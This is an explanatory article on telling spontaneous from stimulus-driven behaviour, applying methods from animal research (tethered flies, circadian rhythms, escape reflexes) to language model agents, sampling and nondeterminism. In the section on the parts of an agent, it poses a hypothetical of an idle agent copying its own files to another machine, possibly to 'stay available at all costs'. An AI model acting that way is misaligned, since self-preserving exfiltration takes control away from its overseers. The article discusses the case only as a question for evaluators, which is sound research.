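# Testing language model agents for spontaneous behaviour with methods from animal research

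## What does it mean for behaviour to come from within?

Behaviour is spontaneous, or what biologists also call endogenous, when no current stimulus explains its occurrence, timing or form. Stimulus-driven behaviour is a response to an identifiable event outside the animal, such as a blink when a puff of air hits the eye. Since the 1930s, psychologists and neurobiologists have worked on telling the two apart in rats, snails, leeches and flies. The same question now arises for language model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps using software tools. When an agent does something nobody asked for, the behaviour may have come from the model itself, or a line in its instructions may have triggered it. The animal experiments are a natural place to look for ways to tell which, but these agents differ from animals in ways that matter to almost every experiment.

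### Emitted and elicited responses

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. Earlier physiologists, including Pavlov, had studied reflexes, in which a stimulus elicits a response. In *Two Types of Conditioned Reflex*, Skinner (1937) called such behaviour respondent and distinguished it from operant behaviour, which an animal emits without an identified trigger and adjusts according to its consequences. For example, a rat in a box presses a lever without any trigger that an observer can identify. When food follows, the rat presses the lever more often.

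A movement alone does not show whether it is a reflex or occurred without a stimulus. An animal flexes its leg when it receives a shock, and sometimes flexes the same leg without one. For a reflex, an experimenter can time the delay between stimulus and response, or compare their sizes. Neither measure applies when there is no stimulus, so Skinner counted how often the response occurred. The experimenter also cannot produce unprompted behaviour at will and "must wait for it to come out".

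Behaviour that follows a cue is harder to classify. Suppose that pressing the lever earns food only while a light is on. After training, the rat presses when the light comes on, which looks like a reflex. Skinner classed it as a "pseudo-reflex", because the light signals when pressing earns food and does not elicit the press as a shock elicits a flexion.

Skinner claimed that some responses have no observable stimulus, but conceded that this should not be asserted lightly. He meant only that no eliciting stimulus was at work when the behaviour occurred, though one capable of eliciting it might well exist. Even this is hard to prove, because an observer who finds no trigger may have missed a draught, a smell or a faint vibration. Skinner also had second thoughts about the word "emitted", which suggests that the behaviour was inside the animal beforehand. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About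 Behaviorism, Chapter 4* quotes his comparison with a hot filament, which does not contain the light before giving it off. In the Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, he says only that an operant response "simply occurred". Domjan (2016), in *Elicited versus emitted behavior*, proposed dropping the contrast between elicited and emitted behaviour altogether.

Removing the senses makes it easier to rule out an unnoticed stimulus. Researchers have taken the nervous system out of a leech and repeatedly given it the same electrical pulse. Sometimes it produces the motor pattern for swimming and sometimes the pattern for crawling. An unnoticed smell can't account for the difference, because the isolated nervous system can't smell. The pulse does explain why the nervous system produces a pattern at all, so only the form of the behaviour is spontaneous, not its occurrence. Many real cases are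 mixed in this way, so Brembs (2010), who reviews the leech work in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, counts as "actions" both behaviours with no discoverable stimulus and behaviours whose delay or size varies so widely that "response" is no longer a useful word.

### Why unpredictability might pay

Björn Brembs, a German neurobiologist, also gives a reason to expect spontaneity in animals. He argues that variability is an evolved trait that brains produce and regulate, rather than noise they fail to suppress. An animal that always does the same thing in the same circumstances is efficient, but anyone who can arrange those circumstances can control it. Variability makes the animal less efficient but helps protect it from such control. It also helps with exploration. When an animal faces a new problem, no stimulus indicates which movement will solve it, so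 the animal has to try something first. In support, Brembs points out that people and most animals behave more variably in new situations.

His example of predictability being punished is the way the tentacled snake, an aquatic hunter from South-East Asia, catches fish. Fish escape from a sudden disturbance with a movement called the C-start. A pressure wave on one side excites a giant neuron, the Mauthner cell, whose fibre crosses to the other side of the body and makes the muscles there contract, while inhibitory cells keep the near side slack. The fish bends into a C, away from the disturbance. Catania (2017) filmed the snakes at 2,000 frames a second and describes in *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* how they exploit this reflex. A fish can begin its turn 6 milliseconds after the shock wave reaches it and complete the bend within 25 milliseconds, about as long as the snake's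 head needs to arrive. The snake lies still with its neck in a J shape until a fish enters the hollow between its head and body. Milliseconds before striking, it moves part of its neck on the far side of the fish. About 80% of the time the fish turns away from this feint and towards the jaws, sometimes straight into the mouth. Newborn snakes that had never caught a fish already aimed where an escaping fish's head would be, so they had not learned to do this.

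Catania weakens the general argument by noting that tentacled snakes are uncommon and that fish face many other predators against which a fast, fixed turn works well. He treats the case as an instance of Richard Dawkins's "rare enemy effect", in which a rare predator exploits a response that is normally adaptive. The C-start suggests that how much predictability harms an animal depends on how common its exploiters are. This is a milder claim than Brembs's view that predictability can never be an evolutionarily stable strategy.

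The cockroach is his example of the opposite policy. Sensors at its rear detect the slight movement of air that an attacker makes, and the insect runs away from that side at an angle that varies a great deal from one escape to the next. A predator therefore cannot aim ahead of it as the snake aims ahead of the fish. Later analysis found more order in the angles than this description implies. *Fleeing cockroaches unpredictable but not random*, from the European Union's research news service CORDIS, reports that cockroaches in several sets of experiments took one of four preferred routes and chose among them unpredictably.

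Some of that spread may result from the geometry of escape rather than serve to confuse predators. Kawabata, Akada and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*, launched a dummy predator at 23 sea bream and recorded 264 escapes, whose directions clustered in separate peaks. Earlier models had predicted a single best direction. The new model included the time a fish needs to turn and the point where the predator's lunge ends, and it reproduced the peaks. It could also produce patterns like those of insects and frogs. Which way the fish was facing made a large difference, and an observer who had not recorded that would have attributed too much of the scatter to the animal's own unpredictability. Variable behaviour is therefore weak evidence of spontaneity until someone has checked for ordinary causes of the variation.

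### Spontaneity and goals

The leech and cockroach examples do not show whether an animal is pursuing a goal. Behaviour is goal-directed if it depends both on what the outcome is worth now and on whether the action causes that outcome. This is separate from what set the behaviour off, so both spontaneous behaviour and responses to a stimulus can be goal-directed or not.

| | No goal shown | Goal-directed |
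|---|---|---|
| **Stimulus-driven** | A reflex, such as the fish's C-start | A rat that presses a lever when a light comes on, for food it wants |
| **Spontaneous** | A fly that turns left and right in a blank arena | An animal that sets out to forage with nothing prompting it |

The C-start is useful to the fish but is not goal-directed in this sense, because the fish bends in response to the pressure wave even when this takes it into a snake's mouth. The rat presses in response to the light, but it does so because of the food. Experimenters can test whether the food is a goal by reducing its value to the rat, a procedure called outcome devaluation. If the rat then stops pressing, that is evidence of a goal.

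The fly is the example most likely to mislead, because it moves without prompting but may have no aim. *The Importance of Being Active* (Brembs, 2008) describes work in which the geneticist Martin Heisenberg and colleagues found that tethered fruit flies keep turning when nothing around them changes. Heisenberg called this capacity "initiating activity". The flies could be searching for a way out, or the turns could be what their motor system produces when left alone. A recording made in a blank arena, where turning has no effect, is not enough to tell which. *Embrace the uncertainty* (Brembs, 2025) suggests that unprompted movement also lets an animal learn which changes in its surroundings it caused. That would explain why flies have the capacity, but it would not show that any particular turn has an aim.

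Foraging belongs in the last cell only if no smell or sight of food started it. Foraging prompted by hunger can still belong there, because hunger arises inside the animal.

### Being the source of one's own activity

Philosophers and modellers have tried to say what makes something the origin of its own behaviour. Later writers most often start from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which sets three conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate those interactions by its own norms or goals.

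The asymmetry condition is the one that bears on spontaneity, and it proved awkward to state. They considered saying that the agent supplies the energy. A gliding bird refutes that, because the wind does nearly all the work and yet the bird is flying somewhere. They considered statistical measures of which side's changes come first. Those struggle with the difference between diving off a cliff and falling off it, since gravity governs both descents and only a split second at the edge distinguishes them. Their solution was to look at who alters the terms of the interaction:

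dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent, E the state of its environment, and Q the set of conditions under which the two affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the third is not, because during some interval T the agent's own state changes p, which is part of Q. For example, a diver standing on rock exchanges forces with it until a few muscle movements change the conditions to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to change the conditions in this way repeatedly, though not continuously.

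Behaviour that originates in an individual is an action only if it also serves one of that individual's own norms. A Parkinson's tremor originates in the person who has it but serves none of their norms, so it is not an action. A kitten warmed by its mother has a need met, but the kitten is not the source of the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food using its own metabolism meets every condition.

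A recent attempt to make the condition mathematical comes from Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They want a system whose triggers can arise internally, and they get one by giving it two levels, each with its own law. Without the auxiliary variables, the model is:

x(t+1) = p(x(t), error(c(t)))
c(T+1) = P(c(T))

Here x stands for physical quantities such as neural states and connection strengths. The symbol sequence c specifies an equation that the functions computed by those quantities should satisfy, for example that applying two of them in either order gives the same result. The error is the difference between the two sides of the equation, and feedback adjusts x to reduce it. The system settles once the error is gone. The upper law P then rewrites the equation, which creates a new error and restarts activity without an outside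 trigger. Without P, the upper level would make no difference, because the physical law alone would describe everything.

The construction shows how an internal trigger could work. But the sequence c has to be stored in something physical, so it is independent of the lower level only because x is defined to exclude that storage. The two equations also allow P to be a clock that steps through a fixed list. Ohmura and colleagues say it is not yet clear how such a system would arrive at goals that mean something to it.

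### The parts of a language model agent

Many language model agents contain something close to a clock that steps through a list. The core of such an agent is a language model, whose weights are billions of numbers set by training and normally fixed while the agent is in use. The model produces nothing until a program gives it a context, which is all the text it receives before its next output: standing instructions, the user's request, earlier steps and the results of tools. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A separate program, the sampler, picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete.

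A language model by itself only generates text. The scaffold, the software around the model, turns it into an agent. It calls the model, carries out any commands in the output, such as "search the web" or "run this file", adds the results to the context and calls the model again. It may also keep memory files, where the agent leaves notes that the scaffold loads in a later session. Some scaffolds have a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals even if nobody has written to it. When such an agent checks a mailbox at nine in the morning and then starts tidying a folder, the timer woke it at nine, random sampling of the model's output may have led it to tidy rather than stop, and a note from last week may have mentioned the folder, though to its owner the agent may seem to have started on its own.

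A language model agent is easier to study than a fly in one respect. An evaluator can save and read the agent's whole context, so no stimulus has to go undetected, as a draught might in a fly experiment. But the agent is harder to study in another respect, because it always has some input and so, strictly speaking, every output follows a stimulus. The useful question is which part of the input, if any, accounts for what the agent did.

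The answer also depends on what one counts as the agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is the source of its action depends entirely on the choice of causal variables, and that in some cases two plausible choices give opposite verdicts. The heartbeat is such a case, because its timer is an external stimulus if the agent is only the weights, but internal if the agent also includes the scaffold. Even with the wider boundary, Barandiaran and colleagues would not say that the agent acts, because they deny that a system acts when an isolated module inside it does the triggering. They also hold that a robot counts as one thing partly because people find it useful to treat it that way, and much the same is true of an agent assembled from a model, a timer and some files. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) uses their three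 conditions to compare language models with living agents. For testing purposes, it is enough to state which boundary is being used and apply it consistently.

Evaluators, who test models before or during use, have practical reasons to care where a goal came from. Suppose an agent with an empty task list begins copying its own files to another machine. If the prompt included an instruction to stay available at all costs, developers can change that instruction, and the finding is mainly about how literally the model follows instructions. If the tendency lies in the weights, it can reappear under other prompts and in every product that uses the same model, and developers may have to retrain the model to remove it. Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases by assigning a goal and watching the agent pursue it. Ohmura and colleagues rank agency in levels, beginning with goal-directedness, goal-switching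 and goal-generating, and an agent can carry out an assigned task very well without getting past the first level.

Memory files make it harder to tell whether behaviour comes from the prompt or the model. A note such as "keep the backup running" is part of the current context, and deleting it may stop the behaviour. But if the agent wrote the note itself in an earlier session, the evaluator has to check what was in the context then.

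## How do biologists tell internally generated behaviour from noise?

### Daily rhythms in constant darkness

Biologists can look for internally generated behaviour by putting an organism in a constant environment, where nothing it can sense changes, and observing what it still does. In 1729 the French scientist Jean-Jacques de Mairan moved a *Mimosa pudica*, a plant whose leaves open by day and close at night, into a room without sunlight. The leaves kept opening and closing. The plant seemed to keep time without the sun, but the dark room shut out only light. According to *Non-visual opsins and their role in circadian photoentrainment*, de Mairan and his contemporaries suspected that the plant could still detect the sun in some other way.

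*Precision Light for the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* credits the botanist Augustin de Candolle with finding that mimosa leaves in constant darkness follow a cycle of about 23 hours. An unnoticed daily cue, such as a slight warming of the room each morning, would have opened the leaves every 24 hours. Instead they open about an hour earlier each day, and after about twelve days they open in the evening, so no daily event outside the plant can be setting them off. Biologists call such a rhythm free-running. De Candolle suggested that daylight normally resets it, which is why plants in a garden keep to a 24-hour cycle.

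Researchers still searched for an outside cause. Helfrich-Förster (2024), in *Erwin Bünning and Wolfgang Engelmann*, describes how the botanist Rose Stoppel studied bean plants whose leaves kept moving without daily changes in light or temperature. She concluded that an unknown "Factor X" in the air was responsible. In the late 1920s Erwin Bünning and Kurt Stern joined her in looking for it. They mainly suspected electrically charged particles in the air, but found nothing. Wilhelm Pfeffer had seen the same leaf movements in 1907 but did not believe in an internal clock, because the movements died away after several days in constant light.

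Bünning's beans had an average period of 24.4 hours, according to *Circadian Rhythms and Hormonal Homeostasis*. That is only 0.4 hours longer than a day, so the plants would take about a month to drift 12 hours. Bünning also crossed plants with short and long periods and found that the offspring inherited the period. A factor in the air would reach every plant in the room alike, so it could not explain why plants of different parentage had different periods. Similarly, in 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer found one fruit fly mutant with a cycle of about 19 hours, another with a cycle of about 28 hours and a third with no rhythm. Later work traced all three mutations to a single gene.

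A free-running rhythm is easy to tell from noise because noise does not repeat at regular intervals, but most unprompted behaviour is irregular. A fly in a blank space may turn left, turn right two seconds later and then fly straight for twenty seconds. This record has no period to compare with the length of the day, and its irregularity could be just noise in the fly's nervous system.

### A fly in a blank arena

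In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tried to determine whether behaviour that varies under constant input does so only because of noise. This would be true under what they called the "robot hypothesis", the view that a brain is a fixed input-output system with noise added. The alternative is that the brain contains an initiator, a mechanism that generates varied behaviour itself. The initiator might follow deterministic rules and still be impossible to predict in practice.

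Maye and colleagues glued each fly by its head and thorax to a copper hook and hung it inside an evenly lit cylinder 58 millimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but not rotate. During an uninterrupted 30-minute flight, a meter measured 20 times a second how hard the fly tried to turn. Sharp spikes in the recordings correspond to the rapid turns of free flight, when a fly can swing through 90 degrees in 50 milliseconds. The researchers reduced each flight to a list of the intervals between spikes and discarded any fly that produced fewer than 300.

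The experiment used three groups of 13 flies. The first group flew in a featureless white arena in open loop, so nothing a fly did changed what it saw. The second group flew in closed loop with a single black stripe on the arena wall. A motor rotated the cylindrical wall against the fly's attempted turns, which let the fly steer. Flies tend to keep such a stripe in front of them, so in this group a stimulus was known to influence turning. The third group also flew in closed loop, but the wall carried an even pattern with nothing to aim at.

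Tethering was essential to the design because when a fly in free flight turns, an observer can't tell whether the fly started the turn itself or the changing view triggered it. A tethered fly's view of the white arena never changes, so a change in view can't trigger its turns.

### Five tests for order

The simplest kind of noise makes a turn equally likely at every moment, whatever happened before. Statisticians call this a Poisson process, and the clicks of a Geiger counter near a steady source are an example. Maye and colleagues tested for it with a method that mathematicians devised for checking random number generators. They cut each list of intervals into consecutive groups of three and treated each group as a point in three-dimensional space, v1, v2, v3 and so on. For independent intervals with variance σ², the steps between successive points satisfy

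average of (v2 − v1) · (v3 − v2) = −3σ²

In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the intervals equals their mean, so the mean alone fixes the expected value. All three groups of flies lay further from that value than computer-generated Poisson sequences of the same length. This rules out a constant rate of random turning. It does not show that the order of the turns matters, because the flies also had more long intervals than a Poisson process would produce, and that alone would be enough to shift the average.

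Maye and colleagues next analysed the excess of long intervals. Long intervals become exponentially rarer in a Poisson process, but much more slowly in a heavy-tailed distribution, often following a power law in which the frequency of intervals of length l is proportional to l^−μ. When μ lies between 1 and 3, the distribution is called a Lévy distribution. Both groups without a stripe fell in this range, and the group with the patterned wall came close to 2, the value that works best in models of searching for sparse, scattered targets. The researchers did not treat this as proof of an initiator, because a Cox process, which is a Poisson process whose rate itself varies at random, can give the same result. A fly's turning rate might vary this way if random events inside or around it made it more or less restless. They simulated a Cox process with turning rates from the blank-arena flies,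 and it also produced a Lévy distribution.

To distinguish the flies from the Cox process, Maye and colleagues examined the order of the intervals using the correlation dimension. Each run of d successive intervals becomes a point in d-dimensional space, and the correlation dimension measures how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. For a random sequence it keeps rising as d increases, because the points spread through all the available dimensions. For a sequence that follows a rule with few variables, it levels off. The values levelled off for the flies but not for the Cox process, though the researchers acknowledge that this difference was subtle and somewhat subjective. For a firmer test, they compared each recording with 1,000 shuffled copies, known as surrogate data, which keep every interval but destroy the sequence. They then calculated how probable the original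 value was among the copies. The probability was below 5% for the flies and above 5% for the Cox process, which indicates that the length of a fly's interval depends partly on earlier ones.

Some random processes have memory too. In a branched Poisson process, for instance, each of a series of random processes sets the rate of the next. Maye and colleagues therefore measured how far the memory extends. They added up the intervals one by one and calculated how much the running total fluctuates over stretches of t intervals:

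F(t) ∝ t^α

If the intervals are independent, the variance of the total grows in proportion to t and its standard deviation in proportion to the square root of t, so α is one half. An α that differs from one half over long stretches means that distant intervals are related. α differed clearly from one half in all three groups of flies. In a ten-level branched Poisson process, it differed only when the links between levels were nonlinear, and the effect was still smaller than in the flies.

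The last test used an S-map, which predicts one part of a recording from the rest by finding earlier moments that resemble the present one and seeing what followed them. A parameter θ sets how much weight the closest matches get. At θ = 0 all earlier moments count equally, and the forecast is a single linear rule for the whole recording. As θ rises, the rule adapts to the current situation. If forecasts improve with θ, the underlying process is nonlinear, meaning roughly that the same small push has different effects in different states. Forecasts of the intervals improved consistently but weakly, and they were poor throughout. Forecasts of the raw turning signal were much better and improved much more. Maye and colleagues took this to exclude every essentially random model, with or without memory. But the raw signal also includes the stereotyped shape of each turn, so some of the success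 may come from predicting how a turn continues once it has begun rather than when the next one will start.

### An agent that matched half of the result

Nerve cells are nonlinear, so Maye and colleagues used a simulated agent, which they called an automat, to check whether nonlinear components automatically produce a nonlinear signature in behaviour. One component activates two others, one for left turns and one for right turns, which inhibit each other. All three follow simple nonlinear equations, and random noise perturbs them.

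The team first adjusted the agent's settings by hand until its output looked like a fly's. With those settings, the S-map found no nonlinearity, although every component of the agent was nonlinear. The team then pushed the components into an unstable range, where small differences grow. The S-map then detected nonlinearity, but the output no longer looked like a fly's, and no setting they reported produced both results.

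They concluded that nonlinear parts are not enough and that the fly's brain must also operate in an unstable state. The first claim is well supported, since their own agent has nonlinear parts but its behaviour shows no sign of them. The second claim rests on the failure of one small model, which they tuned by hand and compared with flies by eye. Another model might reproduce both features without instability.

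If variability in behaviour comes from an unstable brain, noise still has a part in the explanation. Brembs describes such a brain as an amplifier that turns tiny fluctuations into large differences in behaviour, and thinks it makes no difference whether the fluctuations are thermal or quantum. If the noise could be reduced, a noisy robot would become predictable, but an unstable brain would remain almost as unpredictable as before.

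### What supports an internal origin

Flies that could see a stripe also failed the tests for randomness. The intervals between their turns were not Poisson, shuffling the intervals changed their correlation dimension, and their α differed from one half. Since the stripe was influencing their turns, a departure from randomness does not by itself show that behaviour is internally generated. The evidence for an internal origin comes from the white arena, where flies turned hundreds of times in half an hour although nothing they could see had changed. The randomness tests help establish whether the internal source is more than plain noise.

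Flies in the closed-loop groups, which could steer, also showed the nonlinear signature. This helps answer the objection that the flies' behaviour might have been erratic because a world that never responds is strange to them.

The arena was not completely constant. Maye and colleagues did not control sounds, although they had no reason to think any sound was correlated with the turns. A fly also feels its own wings, and it may tire. The argument against Factor X doesn't apply here, because irregular turns have no period that could drift away from a hidden daily cue. The case for internally generated turns rests instead on the inference that any remaining disturbance was small compared with the stimuli known to make flies turn.

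Tiredness also affects the statistics. The Cox process in the simulation drew a new rate at random for every interval, so it had no memory by construction. If a fly turned often at first and gradually slowed down, short intervals would cluster early and long ones late. This pattern would raise α above one half, and shuffling would destroy it. The record would show a kind of memory, but one that reflected only tiredness, and simple shuffling cannot distinguish this from the effect of an initiator.

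Pooling also makes the heavy tails harder to interpret. Maye and colleagues combined the intervals of all flies in a group and fitted a single exponent. If some flies turn often and others seldom, the combined data contain too many long intervals even if each fly turns at a constant random rate. Bialek (2023), in *Long time scales, individual differences, and scale invariance in animal behavior*, warns more generally that individual differences in pooled data can look like long-range correlations, and that long-range correlations can exaggerate individual differences. An analysis designed to separate these effects still found correlations in walking flies that kept the same form from seconds to an hour. Long memory in fly behaviour is therefore probably real, even if the 2007 exponents are rough.

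### What heavy tails and nonlinearity do not show

A heavy tail can also arise in several ways within one animal. Costa, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating landscapes and heavy tails in animal behavior*, found heavy-tailed waiting times in the crawling of the worm *C. elegans* and explained them by slow changes in its behaviour. The heavy tails disappeared in a mutant whose behaviour does not adapt in this way. Brembs reports a comparable experiment in flies walking back and forth in small tubes. Silencing certain neurons in the ellipsoid body, a structure deep in the brain, removed the power law from the timing of the flies' activity. Interventions like these are better evidence than the shape of a distribution because they show that the pattern depends on something in the animal.

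Takahashi and El Hady (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior*, show how little it takes to get a power law. They consider an animal that continues in one mode of behaviour until it meets a limit, such as a wall, and then draws a new mode at random. Suppose that each mode has to pass through a bottleneck, and that a number ε says how far the mode is from the critical point at which the bottleneck closes. The time needed to get through is

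τ = π/√ε

If all values of ε are equally likely, then, since ε = π²/τ², the durations are distributed as

P(τ) ∝ |dε/dτ| = 2π²/τ³

This is a power law with an exponent of 3. The modes closest to the critical point last longest, so they fill most of the record even though the animal starts them no more often than others. The animal is not tuned to the critical point, and no mode benefits it more than another. Brembs interprets the 2007 result as a sign that fly brains operate at criticality, which he considers an evolved mechanism. Takahashi and El Hady argue that researchers must rule out the explanation without tuning before drawing such a conclusion.

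A weakness of Takahashi and El Hady's model is that it assumes successive bouts of behaviour are independent. They tested the model on recordings from *Capturing continuous, long timescale behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster postural data* (McKenzie-Smith, Wolf and colleagues, 2023), of 47 flies filmed in featureless arenas for up to seven days. Under the model, if bout durations had a finite variance, differences in the share of time a fly spends idle would shrink at a definite rate as longer stretches of the recording were compared. In every fly, they shrank more slowly. Takahashi and El Hady attribute this to extremely long idle bouts. The daily rhythm that McKenzie-Smith and colleagues found in all the behaviours they classified could also explain it, because the bouts of a fly that rests at certain hours are not independent.

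Nonlinearity is equally weak evidence of purpose. One of the controls in the 2007 study was the logistic map, a simple equation in which each number determines the next, with a little noise added. The equation has no purpose, yet its output showed the nonlinear signature more clearly than the flies' behaviour did. Maye and colleagues suggest that the flies' turning is an evolved search strategy, but recordings from a blank arena cannot confirm this. Testing it requires experiments in which turns have consequences, like the later ones on flies that learn from their own turns.

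### Free flight and a second look at the data

*Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (Censi, Straw and colleagues, 2013) presented the most direct challenge. The researchers released 88 hungry flies one at a time into an arena two metres across with a red and green checkerboard wall, and tracked them with 11 cameras. They recorded 6,613 rapid turns in about 80 minutes of flight, or 1.37 a second. They then divided the possible situations into 720 cells by the fly's distance from the wall and its heading, and tested whether one number per cell, representing what the fly saw there, could account for the rates of both left and right turns. It could in 93% of the cells. In the exceptions, the fly was close to the wall and pointing straight at it.

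The visual feature did not explain a baseline of about 0.4 turns a second, which is a tenth of the highest rate. Tethered flies with nothing conspicuous to look at turn often enough to account for about three quarters of this baseline. Censi and colleagues conclude that comparatively few turns in free flight are spontaneous, which counts against the idea that an internal search programme governs the flight path. But the baseline is one tenth of the turn rate only where the wall has its strongest effect. It makes up a larger share of turns over whole flights, and would make up a still larger share in a bigger or emptier space.

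This limits what we can conclude about ordinary flight from the finding that flies turn in a blank arena, but it does not contradict that finding. The model also predicts the rate of turning, not individual turns. In the middle of the arena, it gives left and right turns equal probability, which is correct on average but doesn't help predict which way the fly will turn next.

Censi and colleagues also point out a limit to all such analyses. A pseudo-random number generator follows a fixed rule, yet its output looks random to anyone who cannot see its internal state. Similarly, an observer outside the fly cannot distinguish pure chance from a hidden state that follows rules, so the study's baseline combines the two. A language model's sampler usually uses a pseudo-random number generator too, but experimenters can save and replay its state.

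Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, reanalysed the 2007 recordings with a different notion of randomness. The algorithmic complexity K of a sequence is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A long run of alternating left and right turns has a short program ("repeat LR"), whereas a truly random sequence has none much shorter than itself. No procedure can calculate K exactly, so Zenil and colleagues estimated it. They ran an enormous number of very small programs and counted how often each short sequence came out. If m(s) is the probability that a random program produces the sequence s, then, up to a constant,

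K(s) = −log₂ m(s)

so sequences that many programs produce count as simple. They also estimated logical depth, the time that a nearly shortest program needs to produce the sequence. It is low for trivial sequences and for random ones, and high for those that take a lot of computation.

The flies in the blank arena were furthest from random and had the greatest logical depth, while the flies with the patterned wall were closest to random. Zenil and colleagues suggest that flies without stimuli try harder to find a useful strategy, perhaps to provoke feedback. The measurements don't require this explanation. Maye and colleagues had already seen that flies in uniform surroundings often make several turns in the same direction, which makes a sequence easier to compress. A slight tendency to favour one side would have the same effect. The reanalysis used no new flies, so it checks the original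 statistics but doesn't replicate the experiment. Zenil and colleagues also report group sizes of 6, 18 and 13, where the original study had 13 in each, and don't explain the difference.

### Fixed preferences and fresh choices

Differences between individuals are a simpler source of variety, which the turning experiments barely address. If 70 flies out of 100 walk towards a light, each fly may be choosing afresh, with a 70% chance of going towards it. Or 70 of them may always go to the light and 30 always avoid it. The group average is the same in both cases, but in the second no individual fly's behaviour varies.

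One way to tell them apart is to compare each animal with itself. Takahashi and El Hady cut each of the 47 long recordings in half and compared the halves. The length of a fly's idle bouts was a stable trait, with a correlation of 0.85 between the halves. The proportion of its bouts that were idle was much less stable, with a correlation of 0.24.

In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) studied flies' attraction to light, which textbooks often present as a rigid insect reflex. Groups of 80 flies waited in the dark and then had 30 seconds to enter either a bright tube or a dark one. About 70% went into the bright tube. The researchers then retested the bright-choosers and the dark-choosers separately. If the flies had fixed preferences, each group should have repeated its first choice. Three hours later, however, both groups split in roughly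 the original proportions, as the geneticist Seymour Benzer had described decades earlier without publishing data. After 24 hours, the former dark-choosers went to the light less often than the others, but most of them still went.

So few flies chose the dark tube that Steymans and colleagues formed the dark group by combining flies from several runs and adding those still in the chamber between the tubes. Some of the added flies may not have chosen at all, so including them would make the dark group look more like the other flies.

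A single choice is also weak evidence of an individual's preference. Suppose that half the flies go to the light 80% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Flies that chose the light once would choose it again 71% of the time, and flies that chose the dark once would go to the light 67% of the time on a retest. An experiment could easily miss that difference. Flies that chose the light five times in a row would choose it next 76% of the time, compared with 61% for flies that chose the dark five times in a row.

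Steymans and colleagues therefore used an apparatus of Benzer's that gives flies five successive opportunities to walk towards a light and sorts them into six tubes by how often they do so. They retested the flies from each tube the next day, giving each fly ten choices in total. The less often flies had walked to the light on the first day, the less often they did so on the second, but even the most consistent groups contained flies that went the other way. So individual flies have lasting preferences, and their choices still vary around them. The experiment does not show what causes that remaining variation, since random events in the nervous system would split both groups 70 to 30 just as well as an initiator would.

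The lasting preference may partly reflect how readily a fly walks, as well as how it responds to light. In the first experiment a fly had to walk whichever tube it chose, but in Benzer's apparatus a fly that doesn't approach the light stays where it is, so a sluggish fly looks like one that avoids light. Steymans and colleagues put 13 to 15 flies from each tube on a platform between two black stripes, a standard test of walking. The flies that had approached the light least often also covered less distance, walked more slowly and crossed between the stripes less often.

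## What would a constant environment be for a language model agent?

### A single call

Maye and colleagues kept a fly's surroundings constant by gluing it to a copper hook inside an evenly lit cylinder. An experimenter can do the same for a language model by sending it the same context twice. Maye and colleagues were testing whether flies fit what they called the robot hypothesis, a fixed input-output system with noise added. A single call to a language model fits this description because engineers build it that way.

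The two parts are easy to separate, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, do in a tutorial on why agents vary. The network reads the context and gives a score z to every token, meaning every word or word fragment it could produce next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Nothing random has happened so far. The sampler then takes a number u between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator and selects the token whose share of that interval contains u.

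Suppose that an agent with no task can read a file, write a note or pause, and that its context gives these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If u is below 0.7 the agent reads, between 0.7 and 0.9 it writes, and above that it pauses. Entropy measures how variable the outcome is, in bits:

H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

Three equally likely actions would give 1.58 bits. All 1.16 bits come from the sampler, because u determines the action. If the experimenter fixes the arithmetic and the seed (the number that starts the generator), the entropy falls to zero.

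The network helps determine how much the sampler's draw can matter, since in a context where it gave reading a probability of 1, the sampler would always choose reading. The operator also affects the variability by setting the temperature. With the same scores, the variability is 0.51 bits at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.47 bits at a temperature of 2, so the operator can nearly triple it without changing the network.

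The example treats an action as one draw, but real actions usually take many tokens, and each token is added to the context before the network scores candidates for the next one. The whole call is still a fixed function of the starting context and a list of random numbers. The call also has no obvious place for the initiator that Maye and colleagues proposed. A pseudo-random generator is deterministic and hard to predict, as an initiator might be, but it is outside the network and produces the same numbers whatever the context contains.

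### Why identical requests still differ

At temperature zero the sampler always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical replies. On hosted models they often don't, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

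The order of addition changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to batch size, which rises and falls with traffic. The company asked the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds and the standard one took 26.

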